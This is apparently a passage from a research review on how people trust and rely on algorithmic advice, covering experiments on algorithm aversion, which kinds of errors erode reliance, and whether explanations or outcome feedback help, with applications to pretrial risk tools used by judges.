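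In other experiments, people preferred advice from algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that people already use algorithms in place of travel agents, matchmakers and financial advisers, which is hard to reconcile with a general distrust of them. In their experiments, participants made a numerical estimate, received advice, and could then revise the estimate. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. The participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and the preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgement.

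Such studies usually measure the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. If someone estimates a 40 per cent risk, hears 60 per cent and settles on 45, the weight is 5/20, or 0.25. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, used this measure with 1,019 people who had worked in policing or law. About 42 per cent had experience as lawyers or law students, and fewer than 3 per cent as judges.

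In the first of three experiments, respondents read eight profiles based on real defendants in Broward County, Florida, and estimated each defendant's chance of committing another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate, which the researchers attributed at random to a survey of 286 people like the respondent, to a judge with more than ten years' experience, or to an algorithm built from thousands of past records. The second estimate did not depend on the source named.

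Respondents relied mainly on their own judgment, and 79 per cent gave the advice less than half the weight. They gave the algorithm about 6 per cent more weight than the judge, and the judge about 12 per cent more than the survey. The distance between the final estimate and the advice, a simpler measure, did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the judge. So the professionals were at least as willing to use advice from an algorithm as from an experienced colleague.

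In the second experiment, respondents said whether they would issue a search warrant when a source identified a suspect with 75 per cent confidence. Support for a warrant was about 5 per cent higher for facial recognition software than for an anonymous informant, and about the same for the software as for an eyewitness who had looked through mugshots.

In the third experiment, respondents sentenced a first offender for a cocaine offence. State guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years, but the advice was to impose two. Respondents followed the advice more closely when it came from a probation officer or a prosecutor than when it came from an algorithm or a judge. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that people who accept an algorithm's forecasts may not accept its judgements. However, the experiment used only one case, and prosecutors who ask for leniency may be unusually persuasive because they are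 expected to seek harsh sentences.

Respondents' comments often didn't match how they used the advice. One wrote, "I didn't trust the algorithm's advice because I have no idea what it's calculating", but gave it slightly more weight than other sources. Another wrote that algorithms are good but gave the advice no weight. At the end of the survey, Kennedy and colleagues asked what respondents thought of the growing use of algorithms in sentencing and bail, and the answers were more negative than positive. Judges' stated trust in a tool may therefore be a poor predictor of whether they will rely on it.

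None of these respondents learned whether the algorithm's advice was right. The experiments therefore show that legal professionals will use an algorithm they have not yet seen fail, but not whether they would forgive its errors.

### Why the findings differ

The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human, as Logg and colleagues would predict. That preference changed after people saw the model perform.

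| Experiments | Had participants seen the algorithm err? | Human alternative | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) | Some groups | Self or a stranger | Bets | Fewer bets on the model after seeing it |
| Renier and colleagues | Read about one error | Another person | Ratings | Error less acceptable from an algorithm, but less blame |
| Mok and colleagues | Yes | Another person | Ratings | Algorithm rated lower after the first error |
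| Logg and colleagues | No | Mainly other people | Movement towards advice | Algorithm preferred |
| Kennedy and colleagues | No | Judges, the public and others | Use of advice | Algorithm equal or preferred, except in some sentencing comparisons |

Researchers also define "algorithm aversion" differently. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* notes that some use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the best option, so rejecting an algorithm of unknown accuracy would not count. Another explanation, which Logg and Schlund proposed in a 2024 preprint, is that studies of hypothetical choices give different results from studies of real judgements.

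Recent meta-analyses have not found that people are averse to algorithms in every situation. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need to treat the case individually. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations.

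This pattern fits the original experiments. Participants thought humans were better than the model at treating each student individually, but not at treating each state individually, and aversion was much stronger in the student task. The model's advantage was also smaller in that task, so either difference could explain the stronger aversion. An error could turn appreciation into aversion by making an algorithm seem less capable than a person. Kennedy and colleagues did not find aversion when legal professionals forecast reoffending, although one would expect it among judges because bail hearings require attention to the individual.

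Other pooled results also depend on the setting. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, analysed 943 results from 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms in marketing and found that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but value their performance. A meta-analysis of advice from generative AI, summarised by the American Marketing Association in *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, instead reports a strong "human superiority effect".

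These averages combine many kinds of comparison, and most participants were not judges or caseworkers. They are evidence against the idea that people reject algorithms by default, but they are less informative about the narrower 2015 claim that people are put off more by seeing an algorithm err than by seeing a person err. The experiments that hold the error constant support that claim, but they mostly record ratings or a few rounds of forecasting, while a judge may use the same tool for years.

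## Experiments on which kinds of error cost a tool its users

The experiments described so far compare an algorithm's errors with a person's. Other experiments keep the number of errors constant and vary which cases the tool gets wrong, how much harm the errors do, or when they happen. Some measure only trust, while others also measure reliance, which does not always rise or fall with trust.

### Mistakes that people notice

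In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022) tested whether errors on easy cases do more damage than errors on hard ones. They asked 54 people to guess whether sentences from shoppers' descriptions were about a laptop or a jacket. They classed a sentence as easy if everyone guessed correctly ("it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too"), difficult if 70 to 80 per cent did, and impossible if the guesses split roughly evenly ("I am going to buy a new cheap one").

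Another 225 people each saw 30 sentences labelled "jacket" or "laptop" and said whether each label was right. The researchers did not tell them whether a person or a machine had chosen the labels. Four of the five versions of the task used the same even mix of easy, difficult and impossible sentences. In three of those four, 22 of the 30 labels (73 per cent) were right. These three versions differed only in the position of the eight mistakes. Participants then estimated how many labels had been right.

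| Where the eight mistakes fell | Share of all labels that participants accepted | Participants' estimate of accuracy (true figure 73%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 64% | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | 79% | 73% |
| Impossible sentences | 86% | 78% |

People often accepted the understandable mistakes because they had not noticed them, rather than because they forgave them. Participants were not told the correct answers. They accepted 67 per cent of the labels on the ten impossible sentences when eight of those labels were wrong, but 21 per cent of the labels on the ten easy sentences when eight of those were wrong. Some said they agreed with the label when in doubt.

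There is also little sign that an easy mistake counted for more than a hard one once someone had spotted it. People who saw the easy mistakes rejected 36 per cent of all the labels and estimated that 34 per cent were wrong. People who saw the impossible ones rejected 14 per cent and estimated that 22 per cent were wrong, perhaps because they remembered being unsure. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes come to mind more easily. A simpler explanation, that people count the mistakes they see, fits these figures at least as well.

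Doubt also led participants to underrate labels that were all correct. They estimated the accuracy of these labels at 95 per cent when all the sentences were easy, but at only 82 per cent when the sentences were mixed. Most bail cases are closer to the impossible sentences than to the easy ones, because nobody can tell the outcome from the file. Judges may therefore underrate a pretrial tool when it is right and overlook many of its errors.

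### Judging a machine like a student

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) offers a theory of why mistakes on easy tasks might put users off more than mistakes on hard ones, even when people notice every error. In this theory, people judge a machine as they would a student. They assume that it has a single level of ability in a subject, that more able solvers succeed more often, and that everyone succeeds less often as tasks get harder.

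Suppose a tool is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a user expects the success rates in the first two rows below. Bayes' rule gives the other two rows.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Strong tool succeeds | 98% | 60% |
| Weak tool succeeds | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that the tool is strong after one failure | 9% | 33% |
| Chance that the tool is strong after one success | 55% | 75% |

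One failure on an easy task almost settles the matter, because strong tools hardly ever fail there. These inferences are sound if the machine finds the same tasks hard as people do. People go wrong when they assume this of a machine for which it is false, which Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection. If *w* is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1, then the difficulty that a person attributes to a task when an AI attempts it is

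*w* × (difficulty for people) + (1 − *w*) × (difficulty for the AI)

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the theory with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. Adults recruited online solved 67 per cent, and the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023 solved 82 per cent. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for humans. Its results do not show how well current systems do mathematics, but the experiment only needed a machine whose errors did not follow the human pattern.

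The researchers asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and paid them more for accurate estimates. Participants put the chance at about 90 per cent for the easiest problems and 65 per cent for the hardest. A separate group of 222 people estimated the chances for a randomly chosen human at about 85 and 30 per cent. Difficulty therefore affected expectations of ChatGPT about half as strongly as expectations of a person. Part of the difference probably arose because participants believed that machines are good at mathematics.

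Participants then learned whether ChatGPT, or the person, had solved one further problem, and revised their estimate for another. As the theory predicts, a failure on an easy problem lowered the estimate more than a failure on a hard one, but the difference was modest. The published regression implies that estimates fell by about 5 percentage points less for ChatGPT, and 11 less for a person, when the failure was on a problem that 77 per cent of people had failed rather than one that 9 per cent had failed. Successes on hard problems raised estimates for ChatGPT by about 13 points more than successes on easy problems did.

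What people infer from a model's answer depends on the subject of the question as well as its difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux describe research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) on how people generalise from one answer by a large language model to another. People who saw how a model did in mathematics changed their expectations of it in physics but not in literature. Dreyfuss and Raux think their theory can explain this pattern, because people probably see mathematics and physics as requiring related abilities. People's predictions could also be inaccurate, especially for larger models.

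Judges could make the same kind of inference about the PSA. A judge who hears that its violence flag is unreliable might also doubt its missed-court score, assuming that both depend on the same skill. Officials in Multnomah County did not generalise this way when they dropped the flag but kept the other outputs.

### Using a tool for everything or nothing

Projection can also lead people to rely on a tool too much. Someone who assumes a machine has a single level of ability will expect one that outperforms people on hard tasks to outperform them on easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their model, someone who projects fully will end up using an AI for both of two kinds of task or for neither, even when using it for only one would be best. Rejection can last indefinitely, because a person who never uses the AI never sees a result that could change their mind.

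In one experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI. After each decision, they saw whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78 per cent of the problems with a blue border and 23 per cent of those with a green border, while the AI solved 66 per cent of both. Participants then chose who would attempt ten more problems of each colour. Using the AI only for the green problems would give an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for always using it and 10.1 for never using it.

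About half the participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The rest worked with a "black box" described in impersonal terms. In the Morgan group, 34 per cent used the AI for everything, compared with 15 per cent in the black-box group. The best choice was less common in the Morgan group, at 55 per cent compared with 73 per cent.

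Most people in both groups therefore learned where the AI was worth using, though a human-like presentation made this harder. In an earlier sample of 309 people, those given the black box were also less likely to use it for everything, but they were no more likely to make the best choice. Many participants in that sample had misjudged which problems people find hard. For the second sample, the researchers told participants that the blue problems were grade-school level and the green ones high-school level.

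A bail judge has no coloured borders to go by. A tool might do well on defendants with long records and badly on those with short ones, and a judge who assumes it is equally good on all defendants would not think to check.

### Two kinds of useless answer

Outside the laboratory, Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot for parents on the website ParentData.org. Dewey searches a stock of staff-checked answers and picks the one that best matches a user's question. When it errs, it typically gives good advice about something else. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might be told where in the car to install one, or might get a discussion of baby food brands. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily mistake the question for one about installing a seat than for one about baby food.

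The researchers found five pairs of real exchanges of this kind. In each pair, two users had asked the same thing in different words, and parents rated the two answers as equally useless. But the parents thought a reasonable human would be much more likely to make one of the mistakes than the other. The researchers then had 905 parents and expectant parents each read three useful answers followed by two useless ones. About half saw the more reasonable mistakes, and the rest the less reasonable ones.

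The useless answers lowered trust in both groups, but the fall was 75 per cent larger among people who saw the less reasonable mistakes. The fall in their estimates of Dewey's accuracy was 80 per cent larger. At the end, participants chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a list of parenting articles, and the researchers used IP addresses to check who went on to use Dewey.

| Measure of reliance | After more reasonable mistakes | After less reasonable mistakes |
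|---|---|---|
| Chose the link to the chatbot | 49% | 39% |
| Asked it a question within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The figures in the second row represent about 15 and 6 people, so the size of that effect is very uncertain. Matching people by internet address would also miss anyone who switched devices or networks. Still, stated trust and both measures of behaviour moved in the same direction, and people's use of Dewey after the study depended on their own needs rather than on the researchers' payments.

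Dreyfuss and Raux regard the reaction as mistaken. Dewey is accurate on the whole and does not measure similarity as people do, so an answer that looks absurd to a parent is not a sign of poor quality. But the participants' loss of trust was excessive only in light of these facts, which they did not have. They had seen only five answers and did not know how Dewey chose them, so an absurd one could reasonably have suggested a hidden fault, as an omitted conviction did in the earlier example of the broken link to court records.

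### An experiment in which easy mistakes cost little extra

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected to find the same effect but did not. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 577 American adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool made one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex.

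Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents whenever it succeeded. A computer drew a random price for each diagram, and only participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Participants do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them, so the bids measure their reliance on the tool in money.

| Errors in the ten demonstrations | Average bid | What a 50-cent reward would be worth at the demonstrated success rate |
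|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

More errors lowered the bids, as expected. The kind of error made little difference. People bid an average of 23 cents after seeing errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after seeing errors on complex ones, a gap that was not statistically significant.

When the tool made five errors instead of one, participants lowered their bids by only 6 cents, although the value of a chance fell by 20 cents if the tool's success rate is taken at face value. They had to write the instructions themselves, so doubts about their own skill could have lowered all the bids and narrowed the gaps between them. This makes the lack of an effect for difficulty harder to interpret. Anthis and colleagues designed the study to detect a difference of about 5 cents, nearly as large as the effect of four extra errors, so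 it could easily have missed a smaller one.

Before and after the experiment, participants also rated how much AI helps them. These ratings did fall more after errors on simple diagrams than after errors on complex ones, a small but significant difference. An unplanned analysis found that people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones.

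### Whether users can learn the pattern

Anthis and colleagues suggest that two properties of a tool's errors affect reliance. Alignment is how well the pattern of successes and failures matches what a user expected. Clarity is how certain the user can be about what the tool can do. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any person and cannot hold a conversation, but people use it without hesitation because they know exactly what to expect.

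Errors on easy diagrams may have done so little harm in the diagram experiment because the pattern of errors was clear. Every error fell at one end of a scale of complexity, and participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, so they could learn whether the tool failed on simple or complex ones. Someone who realised that it failed only on simple diagrams could bid low on those and high on complex ones, without lowering their average bid.

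In the assembly-line experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people also learned to work with a tool whose errors were nothing like their own, and they did better when the errors followed a simple pattern. In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment, coloured borders marked the boundary, and most participants found the best way to use the AI. Dewey's users saw two unrelated mistakes, so they had no pattern to learn.

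Nobody has yet tested the two properties against each other in the diagram task. Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment in which errors would occur at random or depend on something users seldom notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels. They expect such errors to reduce reliance more than errors that only contradict users' expectations. If so, pretrial tools are at a disadvantage, because much of their error boundary is random.

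### Tools that err where people err

The earlier example of two equally accurate tools showed that a tool whose errors differ from the user's can help more, but only if the user chooses well when the tool disagrees with them. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested how people choose. They first asked 305 people to judge 50 cases from one of three tasks, without advice. The tasks were to decide whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again, and whether a person in a photograph was over 21.

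The researchers used these answers to build three kinds of artificial aid. One made human-like errors, failing only on the cases that people most often got wrong. Another failed only on the cases that people most often got right, and the third failed at random. The three kinds were equally accurate within each comparison. In some comparisons they were as accurate as a majority vote of the participants, which was 60 per cent for reoffending, and in others they were right 84 per cent of the time.

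Another 596 people answered each case, saw the aid's advice and could then change their answer. They learned the correct answer after each of the first 25 cases. For the next 25 they received no feedback, but gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

On five-point scales, people rated the aid with human-like errors 0.4 points more useful and 0.6 points more predictable than the aid with the opposite pattern. They also thought it was 6 percentage points more accurate, although it was not. The human-like aid's ratings for usefulness and accuracy were not significantly higher than the random aid's, which suggests that people lowered their ratings of the opposite aid for failing on easy cases more than they raised their ratings of the human-like aid for making understandable mistakes.

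Its effect on decisions was more complicated:

| | Human-like errors | Opposite errors |
|---|---|---|
| Person's first answer differed from the advice | 26% of cases | 57% of cases |
| Person switched to the advice when it differed | 43% of the time | 26% of the time |
| Person switched to the advice, out of all cases | 11% of cases | 15% of cases |

When the aid disagreed with them, people were much more willing to follow it if its errors were human-like. But an aid that shares people's weaknesses rarely disagrees with them, so it changed fewer decisions overall. People rated the aid with the opposite pattern of errors as less useful, although their final accuracy was slightly higher with it. That difference in accuracy was barely significant and came from an exploratory analysis.

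They could have gained more from it. The published regression allows a rough estimate of how often people followed advice that contradicted their first answer:

| Advice that contradicted the person | Human-like errors | Opposite errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 36% |
| Wrong | 34% | 12% |

People rejected most of the opposite aid's bad advice, as one would expect if errors are easier to spot in cases that people can get right alone. They also rejected nearly two-thirds of its good advice. The gap between the two rejection rates was wider with this aid, but Grgić-Hlača and colleagues do not conclude that differences in error patterns help people tell good advice from bad.

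These aids were extreme, and real tools probably fall between them. The PSA relies on the criminal record that the judge also reads, so many of its errors may be in cases that judges also get wrong. Judges could then find its mistakes reasonable but learn little new from it.

### False alarms and misses

Whether an error is a false positive or a false negative can matter as much as how difficult the case was. Papenmeier and colleagues describe an experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues on a system that found meeting requests in emails and scheduled the meetings automatically. One version was better at avoiding false positives (scheduling a meeting nobody had requested), and another was better at avoiding false negatives (missing a real request). Users cared more about avoiding false negatives and perceived the version designed to avoid false positives as less accurate.

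Other researchers had argued, without testing it, that users generally accept false positives less readily than false negatives. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, conclude from the meeting experiment that this depends on how serious people think the consequences of ignoring an alert would be. Users can delete an unwanted calendar entry in a moment, but they may miss a meeting if the tool overlooks a request. If a tool raised dozens of false alarms a day, users might prefer that it miss some requests instead.

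In bail decisions, this preference depends on how serious the judge considers each kind of error, which also determines the release threshold. A judge who thinks a bad release is four times as serious as a needless detention has good reason to mind a false negative more than a false positive. Users in the meeting experiment could also check their email for requests the system had missed, whereas judges can't see needless detentions because of the selective labels problem. Judges could therefore lose trust in a tool that recommends too much release sooner than in an equally inaccurate one that recommends too much detention.

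### How serious the error is and when it comes

Freel and colleagues studied only false positives, partly because participants in their early tests had responded differently to false negatives. They asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children from harmful images. Each person saw a classifier label 14 images. In most versions, it wrongly flagged one harmless image, which was the first, the last, or at a random point. The mistake was either severe or minor, as rated by a separate group of 117 people. A control group saw no mistakes. Participants then rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5.

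Freel and colleagues report that trust depended on the severity and timing of the error as well as accuracy. They add that even subtle changes in the order of outputs can influence perceptions, especially in settings that seem low-risk. A company could exploit this by ending each session with a correct answer.

The experiment had 16 versions with an average of about 23 people in each, which is a small number for separating the effects of severity, timing and setting. It also measured trust immediately after the last image, and the effect of an error on that image might have faded by the next day.

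Freel and colleagues review conflicting research on when a robot's errors damage trust most. In one experiment, a robot that failed at the end of a task lost more trust than one that failed at the beginning or in the middle, but Rossi and colleagues found that severe errors did more damage at the beginning.

Under the counting form of Bayes' rule, thirteen successes and one failure give the same estimate of accuracy no matter when the failure occurs. A late error deserves extra weight only if the tool may have changed, for example after an update. An early error can do lasting harm because the user may give up on the tool before seeing the successes that would have followed. Judges who receive a PSA report in every case are less exposed to this risk, because they keep seeing the scores even if they ignore them.

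An error's severity also has less bearing on a tool's accuracy than people's reactions might suggest. If a judge releases a defendant with a low new-arrest score who is then arrested for murder, that arrest is the same evidence about the score's accuracy as an arrest for shoplifting would be. The murder should change the judge's use of the tool only if it reveals a fault or a risk of harm that the judge had not taken into account. Some researchers have proposed that trust falls by a similar amount after any noticeable error, but the studies that Freel and colleagues review disagree.

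People may keep using a tool even after their trust in it falls. Freel and colleagues cite an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which participants kept relying on an automated engine monitor even after a simulated catastrophic failure.

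## Experiments on explaining a model or its mistakes

When a tool makes a mistake, the people responsible for it may try to keep its users by explaining the tool or the mistake. They can describe how the model works in general, as the PSA's published points tables do. They can give the reasons for one output, such as the two points that a defendant's age added to his new-arrest score. They can also explain why the tool sometimes fails, for example because convictions from a neighbouring county reach it late. A judge could know all the PSA's points and still not know in which cases the score is likely to mislead.

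### Telling people why an aid might err

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, tested the effect of explaining why an automated aid might err. In three studies, students at Cameron University looked at slides of terrain and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present, while an automated aid gave its own answer. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err. Students given this reason trusted the aid more and relied on it more.

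Dzindolet and colleagues use Parasuraman and Riley's distinction between disuse, which means neglecting an aid that would help, and misuse, which means relying on an aid too much. Giving people a reason for an aid's failures reduced disuse of good aids but encouraged misuse of poor ones.

This reaction is partly reasonable. A student who sees an aid miss an obvious soldier may suspect that it is broken, and a reason for the miss can remove that suspicion. But if an aid has been right on 12 of 20 slides, explaining its eight errors does not change that record. The students could also check the aid by looking harder at the slide, but a judge cannot check a prediction this way.

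### Showing people the formula

Many designers hope that people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online workers, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but both versions predicted the same price for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

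The model had a weakness that anyone could see in its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. The experiment therefore included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. A person who understood the formula should have estimated a lower price than the model predicted.

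| Experiment | Participants | Setting | Did people who saw the formula correct the mistake less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before hearing of the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

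Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people too much to look at, which made them overlook the unusual number of bathrooms. Another possible cause they considered is that participants in the first two experiments had to guess the model's prediction before seeing it. Those who saw the two-fact formula guessed best, so they may already have committed to a figure that was too high. The gap remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing, so guessing cannot be the whole cause.

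The warning, which told people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, improved their estimates and removed most of the gap. This is consistent with information overload but does not prove it. People may instead have trusted the model more because they could see how it worked, and a direct warning would help in that case too.

The third experiment suggests another remedy, having people form their own view first. In court, the judge would read the file and note a provisional decision before opening the risk report. The researchers recommend testing this idea. However, the third experiment gave people less practice than the first two, so the early estimates may not be what closed the gap.

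For ordinary apartments, people followed a visible formula based on two facts no more closely than a hidden one based on eight. They would have made better estimates by accepting the model's figure than by adjusting it. In the first experiment, people with the visible two-fact formula said they were slightly more confident in the model than people with the hidden eight-fact one, but this difference did not recur in the second experiment.

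A public formula can still be useful. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the flaw with bathrooms by reading the formula themselves, and they point out that a hidden model would have made this harder. Unlike their participants, they had time to study the model without having to estimate a price. Publishing the PSA's points may likewise help officials and defence lawyers who examine the tool between cases more than it helps a judge during a hearing. The participants were also members of the public paid a flat fee regardless of how well they did, so professionals might be more careful.

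### Second-guessing a simple rule

Professionals can misuse a visible formula in the opposite way. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment at a large fashion company, where employees decided how many of each product to send to each store. Brown's article for the business school MIT Sloan, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

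For half of the decisions, employees received recommendations from a simple rule, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received them from a machine learning model that they could not easily interpret, which used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays. When employees felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque model and made better decisions with it. Brown reports that when the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the simple rule led to more frequent stockouts and lower sales and revenue.

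To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. When the simple rule produced a surprising number, employees tried to work out where it had come from. They made up a story linking the sales figures to the recommendation, then overruled the recommendation because of that story. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting", because the employees believed they understood the process better than they did. Employees could not see any reasoning to troubleshoot in the opaque model.

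The employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model, and the researchers think this reassured them. The two algorithms therefore differed in at least three ways: how easily people could interpret them, which data they used, and who had helped build them. Employees accepted one system more than the other, but the experiment cannot show how much of the difference was due to interpretability. The researchers attribute the difference to the combination of the model's opacity and the colleagues' involvement.

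In theory, the simple rule had an advantage because an employee who knows that it ignores promotions can adjust for one without counting it twice. Similarly, a judge who knows the PSA's nine factors can tell that a new job is not among them. The employees at Tapestry had that kind of knowledge and still lost money by overruling the rule. The apartment buyers corrected the model too little, while the employees corrected the rule too much. Seeing the formula did not help either group tell good outputs from bad ones.

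### Explanations compared with results

People can also learn about a tool by finding out whether its predictions came true. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared such feedback with explanations in two experiments with 1,511 people. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event, then estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. After seeing an AI system's prediction for each couple, they could revise their estimate. The AI was right about 79 per cent of the time on data it had not been trained on.

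Some participants also saw a bar chart of the facts that most influenced the AI's predictions overall, and others saw one of the facts behind each prediction. Half of each group learned each couple's decision before moving on to the next couple. The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, and accuracy by the distance between the final estimate and the outcome. The figures below are the midpoints of the published confidence intervals, in standard deviations.

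| Effect of adding | Reliance, experiment 1 | Reliance, experiment 2 | Size of error, experiment 1 | Size of error, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | +0.30 | +0.27 | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| General explanation | +0.15 | +0.09 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Explanation of each prediction | +0.13 | +0.14 | −0.05 | +0.01 |

Learning the outcomes clearly increased reliance in both experiments. Only one of the four estimates for explanations was statistically significant, and that result depended on how the researchers calculated reliance. But all four estimates were positive, so explanations may have a small effect. Neither kind of explanation made people noticeably more accurate, and learning the outcomes significantly improved accuracy only in the first experiment.

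Outcomes raised reliance more than accuracy, partly because they made people's reactions more extreme. The share of estimates that moved away from the AI's prediction rose from 3.2 to 6.6 per cent, and the share that moved past it rose from 8.5 to 21.3 per cent.

In an exploratory analysis, Ahn and colleagues examined how people's judgments changed from one couple to the next. People who followed the AI and then saw the outcome usually gave its advice more weight on the next couple. But if their own first estimate had been better than the AI's, so that following it made them less accurate, they gave its next prediction less weight, and their next estimate tended to be worse. People who did not learn the outcomes did not reduce their reliance in this way.

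This resembles the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found, but here people could lower their reliance by degrees, and the researchers could observe the change one prediction at a time. Relying less on the AI worsened their results because it was still better on average.

Bail judges cannot get this kind of feedback in full because of the selective labels problem, and they are more likely to hear about a bad outcome than an uneventful one. Participants' trust rose steadily as they saw the AI succeed and dropped when it failed. Judges' trust may rise less after successes but still drop after a failure.

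### Whether explanations expose errors or only raise agreement

An explanation that makes people accept more of a tool's advice is useful only if it doesn't also make them accept more bad advice. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and to say which of two photographs showed more people. Some questions came with a recommendation from a real image-recognition model, which was wrong in half of the cases the researchers selected.

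| Share of correct answers | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 59% | 72% |
| With correct advice | 91% | 90% |
| With wrong advice | 22% | 35% |

For some of the questions with advice, participants also had to watch short videos about the model's design, its training data, its accuracy on similar images and the numbers behind the recommendation. People who had to watch the videos followed the advice more often than those who received only the advice, by a statistically significant 8 percentage points for crowds and a non-significant 3.7 points for animals. They followed both right and wrong advice more often, and the videos did not improve their accuracy when the advice was wrong.

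Much of this agreement was reasonable given what participants knew. According to the videos, the model was 72 to 93 per cent accurate, depending on the type of image, and participants could not have known that the researchers had chosen so many of its failures. Someone who identifies 59 per cent of animals correctly without help should usually follow a model that accurate. Agreement was harder to justify when the video showed that the model gave both answers very low and nearly equal probabilities, as it did for some animals. Yet watching the video did not make participants overall more likely to reject the advice in these cases.

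The effect of the video about the recommendation may depend on the viewer's knowledge. After watching it, participants who had done well in a test of mathematics and machine learning tended to reject doubtful advice more often, while those who had done badly tended to reject it less often. Most of these differences were not statistically significant.

Suresh and colleagues cite research in which more detailed explanations made even doctors trust a clinical tool more, including when its suggestions were wrong. They also cite an experiment in which extra information increased agreement even though the information was fake.

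Some kinds of explanation have done better. Ahn and colleagues describe a study by Wang and Yin in which two of four explanations modestly improved the judgement of people who knew more about the subject, but none helped people who knew little about it. In a study by Chen and colleagues, explanations that listed the important facts led to over-reliance, while explanations that showed similar examples helped people and the AI do better together. Examples may help because people can compare them with their case and see when the tool has matched it to the wrong examples. A PSA report that lists nine factors is closer to the explanations that led to over-reliance.

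### Apologies for different errors

Chatbots often explain their errors when apologising for them. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to imagine being Alice, a user whose chatbot gave the wrong time for a reservation, suggested nursing or teaching because she was a woman, or cited an article that did not exist. For each error, participants compared three types of apology in pairs: a bare "I'm sorry", one that gave a cause, and one that expressed sympathy for the harm. A correction followed each apology.

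| Error | Preferred apology | Cause given in the explanatory apology |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory | The chatbot had not allowed for the time zone |
| Gender bias | Sympathetic | The training data contained stereotypes |
| Invented citation | No clear preference | The chatbot relies on patterns and does not verify its answers |

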